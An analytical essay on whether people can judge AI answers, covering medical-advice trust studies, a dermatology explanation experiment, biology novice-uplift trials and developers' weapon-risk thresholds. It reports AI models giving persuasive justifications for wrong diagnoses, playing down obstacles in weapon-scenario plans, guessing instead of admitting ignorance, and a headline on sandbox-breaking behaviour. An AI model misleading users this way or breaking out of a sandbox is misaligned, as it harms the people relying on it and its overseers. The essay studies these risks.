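People who talk to a chatbot can go wrong at several steps. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested only how people evaluate answers. They gave participants a medical question with a finished answer and asked what they thought of it. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025, but the AI answers came from GPT-3, a 2020 model that made far more mistakes than current ones.

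The questions came from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers to 150 of these questions, and the team classed 56% as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. The team then recruited 300 people for three experiments and showed each person ten answers from a pool of 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate AI answers and 30 answers that doctors had posted on the website.

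In one experiment, 96 people rated answers from AI and doctors without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI answers as the accurate ones, with average ratings of 3.85 and 4.00 on a five-point scale.

Approval from such a reader is worth very little. Out of 100 of GPT-3's answers, 56 accurate and 44 inaccurate, readers would approve about 53 of the accurate ones and 38 of the inaccurate ones. The share of approved answers that are accurate is then

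53 / (53 + 38) = 0.58

compared with 56% before anyone read them. Rejection means more, because only about a third of the rejected answers would be accurate. But readers rejected fewer than one AI answer in ten, so this rarely protected them.

The "inaccurate" category was broad, though, and could include answers whose accuracy most of the physicians had rated as "maybe". Readers who accepted one were therefore not always accepting a plain error. The preference for AI over doctors is also less striking than it sounds. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that the doctors were volunteering on a forum and may not have given their best answers. One doctor's reply, about how a football player should tape his fingers, is full of typing errors and hard to follow. Readers said they understood the AI answers better, which may explain much of the preference.

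In another of the experiments, the researchers labelled the answers at random as the work of a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance, and the labels made little difference overall. People trusted accurate AI answers more when the label said a doctor had written them, but that label didn't increase their trust in inaccurate ones. This is some evidence against the trust view, because the doctor label should have increased trust in both if people relied mainly on the source. However, a label in an online survey is a weak substitute for a doctor someone has known for years.

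Physicians reacted more strongly to the source than laypeople did. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them less accurate and less complete than the doctors' answers. A separate group of physicians who didn't know found no significant difference.

### When following the AI pays

People who can't tell when an AI system is wrong might still benefit from following it if it is right often enough. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how much people gain from correct advice and lose from incorrect advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. Its main figures match the preprint's, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

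In the spring of 2024, researchers asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The participants had a short lesson and some practice first. An AI system gave its verdict on every photograph, and the researchers chose each participant's photographs so that ten of the verdicts were right and two were wrong.

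Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the system's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the diagnosis, three similar photographs, or a written explanation. An image classifier made the diagnoses, and a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V from 2023, wrote the explanations. The researchers told GPT-4V to justify whatever the classifier had concluded, so it also justified the errors.

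AI advice raised overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the changes in percentage points for each type of explanation. The last column shows the accuracy the AI would need for its advice to do no net harm.

| What people saw with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
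| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

Written explanations did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong. Because it was right ten times out of twelve, the net effect was

(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = 7.7 percentage points

which matches the overall gain that Xu and colleagues report. If p is the AI's accuracy, the gains and losses cancel when

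p × 13.4 = (1 − p) × 21.1

so p = 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1) = 0.61. An AI that was right less than 61% of the time would have left people worse off than no AI at all.

This assumes that the gain from a correct verdict and the loss from a wrong one stay the same at every level of accuracy, which is unlikely. People who often saw the AI fail would probably follow it less. Those who rarely saw it fail might follow it more readily, so each error would do more damage.

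People lost more from wrong advice than they gained from correct advice, but much of the difference arose because they got about 70 in every 100 decisions right without AI. That left only 30 that correct advice could improve, but 70 that wrong advice could spoil. If people had adopted the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements whether it was right or wrong, they would have lost 2.3 times as much from wrong advice as they gained from correct advice (70/30). The actual ratio was 1.6 (21.1/13.4), so people seem to have had some ability to tell correct advice from wrong, unless the photographs that misled the AI were also much harder for people.

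The break-even accuracy also hardly varies between the four types of explanation. Written explanations made people follow the AI more but don't seem to have made them much better or worse at knowing when to follow it. A fluent explanation increased *automation bias*, which is following a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

The explanations were persuasive partly because they contained few completely made-up claims. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the error by pointing out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the participants had just learned about it. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers after reading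 a written explanation.

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between overlooking a melanoma and worrying about a harmless mole, though the first mistake is much worse. The AI mostly helped people avoid false alarms, raising accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed these moles, so an overall gain of 6 points implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanomas.

People who needed more help were also easier to mislead. Those who accepted both of the AI's errors had been right 65.8% of the time without it, compared with 72.5% for the rest.

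### Whether expertise protects people from wrong advice

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians in the summer of 2024 and found that wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. Zewe reports Xu's explanation that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasoning against their training. A layperson may use the same reasoning to form an opinion in the first place.

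However, the researchers warn that the two results are not directly comparable, because the physicians had a much harder task. The laypeople chose between two answers, while the physicians had to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options and could enter three guesses. Without AI, the physicians' first guess was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points.

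The physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice could partly reflect how hard their task was. They had only about 11.5 points of accuracy to lose, compared with about 70 for the laypeople. Even if wrong advice had led the physicians to abandon half of their correct diagnoses, their accuracy would have fallen by only about six points.

To deal with this problem, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. After adjusting for other differences, the share they classed as deferential to the AI was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was also higher among participants with less experience of skin disease.

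This is better evidence that expertise protects, because both groups did the same task. But the researchers classed people as deferential if they got wrong every photograph that the AI got wrong. When there are only two possible answers, a wrong answer on such a photograph must match the AI's. In the open-ended task, a student could ignore the AI, name a different wrong disease and still count as deferential. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of knowledge, and students probably know less anyway.

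Other studies of doctors suggest that the protection is incomplete. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), researchers gave 46 physicians who assess skin problems a language model's answers to 16 questions each, without telling them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate with the model's help but also relied on it when it was wrong.

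Expertise can also stop people from using good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. A doctor who habitually overrules an AI system will avoid its errors but also lose many of its correct answers.

Written explanations also don't affect every expert in the same way. The primary care physicians gained 17.7 points from advice with a written explanation and 25.8 from the verdict alone, although chance could account for the difference. Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with an AI's verdict alone and 82.7% accurate when they also saw its reasons. Seeing the reasons, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

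### Seeing the AI's answer first

Some participants in the skin study gave their own opinion before they saw the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Columbia DBMI reports that people who saw the AI's opinion first deferred to it more, and that the effect was particularly strong among physicians who read written explanations. Seeing the AI's opinion early can anchor people, so that they look at the photograph for signs that confirm it.

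The evidence that seeing the AI's advice first increases deference is weaker than the evidence that explanations do. Among laypeople, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's advice came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share was 19 points higher. The order did not significantly affect either group's final accuracy.

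The two groups also differed in more than when they saw the AI's advice. People who saw it first made their final decision after the researchers had hidden it, while the others could still see it. If an early verdict does anchor people, the anchoring lasted after the verdict was hidden, but hiding it may also have led some people to reconsider.

A patient who consults a chatbot usually already has some idea of what is wrong. In that respect the woman with the swollen calf is in the safer position. But if she assumes she has strained a muscle, she may ask only whether rest will help. Several participants in the British trial asked similarly narrow questions, such as whether stress could cause their symptoms, which limited what the model could tell them.

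### When a photograph replaces the description

None of the three main studies used a model released after the spring of 2024. Research on newer models has begun. One registered trial, listed by Syfrah, compares laypeople using the Chinese model DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine.

One trial published in 2026 did find a clear benefit from AI. In *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, Lutton (2026) describes how a team led by Rory Sayres of Google showed 2,345 people photographs of skin problems from 127 real patients and asked them to imagine that the problems were their own. Participants with a prototype AI app named the right condition 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who could use only ordinary tools such as web search.

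With a photograph, people didn't have to know which symptoms to mention, which may explain why AI helped here and not in the British trial. Web search works poorly for someone with a rash they can't name, because they don't know what to type. The AI app gave these people access to possible answers they would have struggled to find on their own.

A third group used the same app, but with suggestions from panels of dermatologists instead of the AI. They named the right condition 36.2% of the time. Better suggestions helped a good deal, but nearly two-thirds of the answers were still wrong. Some of the errors may have come from the panels, since dermatologists can disagree about a photograph, but some probably came from the users. *Towards Better Health Conversations* notes that people who use such apps tend to fix on the example pictures shown with the suggestions, and a rash can look like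 a picture of the wrong condition.

The AI app also raised people's confidence. In the group without it, 41.2% of participants felt confident about naming the condition, compared with 62.3% in the group with it. Confidence rose more than accuracy did, so the gap between the share who felt confident and the share who were right was 33 points without the app and about 40 points with it. Participants who used the app were better at naming skin conditions but no better at knowing what to do next.

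## Whether AI gives non-experts usable skill in dangerous biology

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting tasks that modelled making a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources, usually the internet.

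Because the trial bears on misuse, poor performance by its participants is reassuring. The trial could have settled much of the dispute about access if one group had received a folder of correct instructions chosen by an expert.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. The team gave them goals without instructions and trained them only in safety and in using AI. They attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each, could repeat a task as often as they liked, and had nobody to ask for help. The virus was a type that doesn't cause disease.

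People in the AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't have held the AI group back. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet-only group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

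The team had expected far more people to finish, planning for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. A separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of success, so it does not prove that AI doesn't help novices. It is better evidence that people who know the field underestimate how hard the work is for beginners, with or without AI.

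Results on individual tasks tended to favour the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. But growing cells was one of several tasks, and the others showed no significant difference.

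After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in every 100 novices would succeed at a task using the internet, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%.

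The team also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. The steps come in sequence, and a group that is ahead at one step will usually still be ahead at the next, so these results amount to far fewer than 21 separate pieces of evidence. They are still consistent with a modest benefit that a count of finishers would miss.

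### Faster orders, but no better ones

Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues found that AI users placed their first orders sooner than internet users, but both groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates.

The timing and accuracy of orders separate access from evaluation better than the completion rates do. Ordering takes no hands-on skill. People can order once they have a plausible list, and the AI gave them one sooner. But to order correctly, they need either a correct list or the ability to notice its errors. If lack of access had been the main obstacle, the AI group should have ordered correctly more often as well as sooner.

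This doesn't fully separate access from evaluation, because the models often proposed wrong materials and may sometimes never have proposed the correct ones. As a made-up example, suppose both groups ordered correctly 40% of the time. If the correct materials came up for 80% of AI users and 50% of internet users, then half of the AI users who saw them picked them, compared with 80% of the internet users who did. In that case, the AI improved access, but its users were worse at evaluating what they saw. If the correct materials came up for 50% of both groups, the AI improved neither access nor evaluation. We can't tell these cases apart from the order rates alone. Even in the second case, someone able to evaluate a list that lacked the correct materials would have rejected it and asked again.

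Hong and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer and may not know what to ask next. Between the second week and the last, AI users came to think that AI was helping them less, while internet users grew more convinced that it would have helped them. The AI users had in effect seen the models' track record, the kind of evidence that Goldman rates highly, but knowing that an adviser is often wrong is not enough to identify which of its answers are wrong.

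### Tests on a computer

AI made much more difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), where novices had to produce answers rather than laboratory results. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" describes research that can be used for good or harm.) The study used eight sets of hard problems relevant to biosecurity, ranging from multiple-choice questions to long programming tasks.

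Ten people with non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, which lasted up to 13 hours. Most of them did only one task, either with or without AI.

After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, or about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but the confidence interval they give for that figure is for a ratio of odds. Strict scoring held accuracy down on several of the tests, because people had to pick out every correct statement from a list and got no credit for a nearly right answer.

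Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of questions. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts could use a search engine but not AI, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less than the novices had. The result shows that novices with AI can produce better answers than virologists working under these conditions, but not that they know as much virology.

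The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, the experts scored 32.5%, and novices with AI scored 25.3%. As in the British health trial, people did not get as much from the models as they could have.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when novices had AI, the share of their written responses that corrected a major error rose by 37 percentage points, while the share containing independent research or explanation didn't change significantly. They conclude that error correction may explain more of the gain than the information the models supplied. This is weak evidence, because a language model classified the responses and the estimate is imprecise. But if the conclusion is correct, the AI did part of the evaluation for people who could not do it themselves. Only 12% of the participants rated error detection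 as the most useful help they received.

### When everyone had the key paper

The advantage from AI disappeared on one set of tasks, a long virology exercise. Novices with AI scored 0.534 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.582, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect this meant participants had to read the right source but not find it.

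If they are right, much of the AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding relevant material. That supports the access view. It also weakens the argument that public information needs no protection, because the paper was public and having it still seems to have mattered. But someone who knew the field had chosen the paper from a large literature, so participants also received an expert's judgement. The result therefore suggests that AI helps people find and choose sources, but it doesn't show which matters more.

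The comparison is also weak. No group attempted the exercise without the paper, so it is unclear whether AI would have helped people who lacked it. The models did not have the paper and had to find their own literature, so some novices may have followed advice based on worse sources than the paper they had been given. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. Some models also refused to help, which could only have held back the AI group.

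A better test would randomly give the paper to half of the people with AI and half of those without. If AI helped people who didn't have the paper a lot but made no difference to those who did, Zhang and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

Participants' scientific backgrounds seem unlikely to explain the result. The exercise went to people with such backgrounds, who might have needed less help than the others, but participants from the same pool also took the programming tasks, and AI raised the average score on one of those from 0.167 to 0.778.

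### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the difference between the laboratory and computer test results. Refusals can't explain it either, because the laboratory trial used the less restricted models and still found the smaller effect.

Chance may account for part of the difference between the two studies. From a baseline of 5%, the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12%, or 2.4 times the rate without AI. The high end of Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is 2.62 times. The ranges just overlap, so the true effects could be similar, but only if chance made Zhang and colleagues' estimate too high and Hong and colleagues' too low.

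Elicitation probably matters more. A specialist writes a test question in full and in technical language, and a novice can pass the whole thing to an AI model. In a laboratory, the novice sees that something has gone wrong and has to decide what to describe. The models in the British health trial also did worse in conversation than when given a full description. Some laboratory participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so more use alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

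A lack of hands-on skill is the most obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show tacit knowledge that text leaves out. Yet growing cells was supposed to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the internet group managed it unaided. It was also the task in which AI helped most. AI users had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models' answers about what to use were often wrong. Many of the failures therefore began with bad information, before manual skill mattered.

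The length of the work also affects what a study can detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has four stages. Internet users pass three of them 60% of the time and the fourth only 10% of the time. AI raises the first three rates to 70% and does nothing for the fourth. The shares who finish are then

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 2.2% without AI

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 3.4% with AI

AI has raised the completion rate by more than half, but in two groups of 77 people this would mean about two finishers without AI and three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A test of separate questions would easily detect the same improvement, because every correct answer adds to the score.

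Errors also have more time to do damage in a longer project. Someone who copies a wrong answer into a test loses one mark, whereas a wrong choice in a laboratory can waste days of work that depended on it. A test also can't show whether the person understood the answer they submitted. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the responses often contained model-written text. Submitting text without understanding it may be enough for an attacker who needs only a plan, but not for one who has to carry out the plan and respond when it fails.

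Together, the two studies suggest that by 2025 AI could already give novices answers they would not have found alone, but that having those answers removed only a small part of the difficulty of laboratory work. Neither study reproduces a real attempt to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and letting people do the stages separately. But an attacker could spend much longer than 156 hours and use a better model.

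### People with some training

If non-experts fail partly because they can't tell good answers from bad, AI may be most helpful to people who can. A graduate student in a neighbouring field, for example, knows enough to ask a precise question, doubt an odd answer and handle basic equipment. Someone with no training lacks these skills, and a leading specialist needs less help.

The two-factor model shows why the difference could be large. Suppose AI raises the chance that the correct answer appears from 30% to 90%. A beginner who picks the correct answer 20% of the time when it appears goes from a 6% chance of ending up with it to 18%, a gain of 12 percentage points. A partly trained person who picks it 70% of the time goes from 21% to 63%, a gain of 42 points. A study that reports uplift only as a ratio would show no difference between them, because both become three times as likely to end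 up with the correct answer.

Anthropic has published some evidence for this in its *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on tests in which experts and non-experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.1 on scenarios involving biological and chemical weapons. The model tended to offer optimistic plans and play down obstacles, but it readily revised the plans when challenged. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Some of its figures were guesses. It almost never invented a citation, but it occasionally misrepresented a real paper's findings, which only someone familiar with the field is likely to notice.

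The same document describes an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and someone experienced in using AI, had 16 hours to write a plan. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher because the specialists noticed technical problems that the model had not mentioned. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

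Five teams are too few for firm conclusions, and every participating biologist already had a doctorate. The exercise shows that AI can help a trained biologist work in an unfamiliar specialty, but it did not compare trained biologists with beginners. In another test, Anthropic's science fellows used the model for a harmful design task. They found that they needed their expertise to frame questions that produced useful answers, so scientific training seems to help people get useful answers from the model as well as evaluate them. Their plans still had significant gaps, and graders rated the plans only marginally feasible.

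The laboratory trial doesn't support the argument, but it is also a weak test of it. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on how well participants grew cells depended on their previous experience in biology. But they admitted only people with very little practical experience, so the comparison reveals little about graduate students.

*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, a September 2026 CBS News story, reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The case shows that a developer can't assume worrying users will be amateurs, though the quoted wording leaves the scientists' intentions open and one case can't establish who poses the greatest risk.

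### How much the number of non-experts matters

The usual reply is that there are far more non-experts. Even if each of them has a tiny chance of success, a small increase in that chance across a very large group could outweigh a big increase among a few thousand graduate students. Zhang and colleagues describe the worry this way and conclude that AI widens the pool of people who could attempt to misuse biology.

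Whether numbers win depends on how far apart the chances of success are. Suppose that there are 100 would-be attackers without training for each one with some, and that a weapon takes five stages. If the trained person passes each stage 80% of the time and an untrained person 20% of the time, the expected numbers of successes are

1 × 0.8⁵ = 0.33 from the trained person

100 × 0.2⁵ = 0.03 from the 100 untrained people

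The one trained person is then about ten times as dangerous as all the others together. These rates are far too high for a real weapon, but the comparison depends only on their ratio. A fourfold advantage at each of five stages multiplies to about a thousandfold, much more than a hundred extra people can make up for.

If AI raised each untrained person's chance at each stage to 40% and did nothing for the trained person, the 100 untrained people would be expected to produce about one success, three times as many as the trained person. The argument about partly trained users is therefore strongest while AI leaves beginners far behind at some stages, and weaker if AI narrows the gap at every stage.

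In 2025 there was little sign that AI gave non-experts usable skill in dangerous biology. A separate gain of 1.42 times on each of the three core tasks in the laboratory trial would multiply to 2.9 times for the whole sequence, but Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This may be partly because people who succeed at one stage often succeed at the next, with or without AI, so gains at different stages don't simply multiply. The estimate is also too uncertain to rule out a much larger effect.

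### Developers' assessments in 2026

Before either study came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with added protections aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Participants in both studies later used the model. The laboratory trial's weak result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because the trial was too small to rule out uplift.

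Anthropic now uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new type of weapon. Neither threshold concerns people with no training. CB-1 covers roughly the partly trained people identified in the argument above, and CB-2 organised groups that can already judge a good deal for themselves.

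In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2. It came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic says it is hard to establish for certain whether its models have crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it assumes they have and applies the corresponding safeguards.

Models have changed considerably since the two studies. On the virology test where Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 27.7% with AI, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% working alone, compared with an expert average of 22%. Yet the biology experts who tried the model gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models equal to a world-leading specialist.

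Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 partly because its mistakes took significant expertise to catch. This reasoning ties the risk of misuse to the ability to evaluate information, since the company is counting on attackers to be misled by errors they can't see. That is reasonable for the current model, but the protection disappears if the errors do, and Anthropic says it is working to fix these weaknesses. The company also suspects that they were somewhat worse in the version it tested, which lacked safety training, so an attacker using the standard model might encounter fewer of them if the safeguards let the request through.

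Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, again assumes CB-1 and rules out CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical tests and had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already used for other models.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work on a research problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without it. But no report so far had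 scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The teams' results resemble the orders in the laboratory trial, in that AI saved a lot of time but did not make the work reliable. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, such as citing research that is only superficially relevant and overestimating how new a minor variation is. The participants believed they could not have managed without AI, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison group would have provided, because the internet users in Cambridge also became increasingly sure that AI would have helped them.

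Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic reached it. The company hasn't made clear what score would have changed its decision, and Mowshowitz doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. In an earlier post, *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had made CB-2 harder to reach. The threshold used to cover any model that significantly helped people to develop new weapons, and it now covers only a model that can replace a world-leading specialist. If people trying to develop weapons are held back by more than a lack of scarce expertise, a model could make them much more dangerous and still stay below the threshold. That criticism fits the evidence that AI can already bring a generalist close to a specialist's level.

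Most members of the public can't use Mythos 5.2 for this sort of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone but has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The novices in Cambridge had weaker models but no such safeguards. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary Fable user could do, and they probably understate what a novice could do with an unfiltered model from late 2026.

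## Whether more reliable AI removes the need to evaluate

A person who can't judge an AI system's answers may not need to if the answers are nearly always right. The woman with the swollen calf could describe her leg, read that she may have a clot and go to hospital without weighing one explanation against another. A would-be attacker could ask which of a dozen published methods works and believe the reply. If AI systems become that reliable, access alone will be enough to help both the patient and the attacker.

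Checking a reliable source can even do harm, because people who check also reject some correct answers. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and its user checks every answer. She catches half of the wrong answers and corrects half of those she catches, but she also replaces one in ten correct answers with a wrong one. Out of 2,000 questions, the system gets 1,900 right. She loses 190 of those and corrects 25 of the other 100, so she ends up with 1,735 correct answers, or about 87%, compared with 95% if she had never checked.

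In general, checking improves her results only if

(1 − r) × c × s > r × f

where r is how often the system is right, c is the share of its wrong answers that she catches, s is her chance of then finding the right one, and f is the share of its correct answers that she rejects. This particular user should check only a system that is right less than 71% of the time. As systems improve, a person has to become a better judge to add anything at all.

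The result changes if she takes every answer she rejects to a nurse who is always right. Rejecting a correct answer then loses her only an afternoon, and she ends up right 97.5% of the time, which is better than the system alone.

### Novices who deferred more

The computer tests in biology provide some evidence for deferring to AI. Zhang and colleagues observed that novices who deferred more to the models tended to perform better, and warn that relying too little on AI may become a more serious mistake as models improve. This fits their finding that models often did better alone than novices did with them. On the molecular biology test, where the gap was nearly twofold, most novices would have done better by copying the best model's answers.

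About 83% of participants who had AI tried at some point to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Some of that checking probably replaced right answers with wrong ones, as the arithmetic above predicts.

However, an association between deference and good scores doesn't show that deference caused them. People may have deferred more on questions the models were more likely to get right. The models were also far too unreliable to remove the need to evaluate their answers, since anyone who copied the best model's answers on molecular biology would still have been wrong about half the time.

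People did add something on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects. On the questions that Zhang and colleagues used, novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone and 10.7% for the average model. The novices could compare several models and search the web, which may explain the gain. But the full questions were also online, and the team stopped collecting data on that set early because a few participants found them. Some of the apparent skill may therefore have been good searching.

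Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were, to measure *calibration*, or how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Participants who said they were completely confident scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it. AI users were better calibrated, but people who are right less than half the time when they feel certain are still poor judges of when to ask for help.

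AI users also felt certain more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with AI are certain about 60 of every 100 answers and people without it about only 20. At the accuracy rates above, the first group will be certain and wrong 33 times and the second group 13 times. People can therefore be better calibrated and still make more mistakes that they feel certain about, which they are least likely to check with a nurse.

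### What a system does when it doesn't know

Even a very good system will not know some things, and people who defer to it need its answers to make that clear. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields that include health, law and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 questions, and models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Models can also decline to answer.

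Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate: of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the share on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. This means that when the model lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

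In October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These leading models from the same autumn behave very differently at the limits of their knowledge.

The most accurate models guess more than some less accurate ones. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The firm also gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable's was 46, so out of 100 questions it got 68 right and 22 wrong and left about 10 unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and 11% rate work out to about 59 right and 5 wrong. When the models gave a full answer, Fable was right about 76% of the time and Gemini more than 90%.

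Someone who can recognise a wrong answer is better off with Fable, because they can discard its 22 mistakes and still have nine more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon gives, but Gemini 4 Carbon is safer for someone who will believe whatever they read. The questions are deliberately hard, though, and both models would presumably do much better on the ordinary questions most patients ask.

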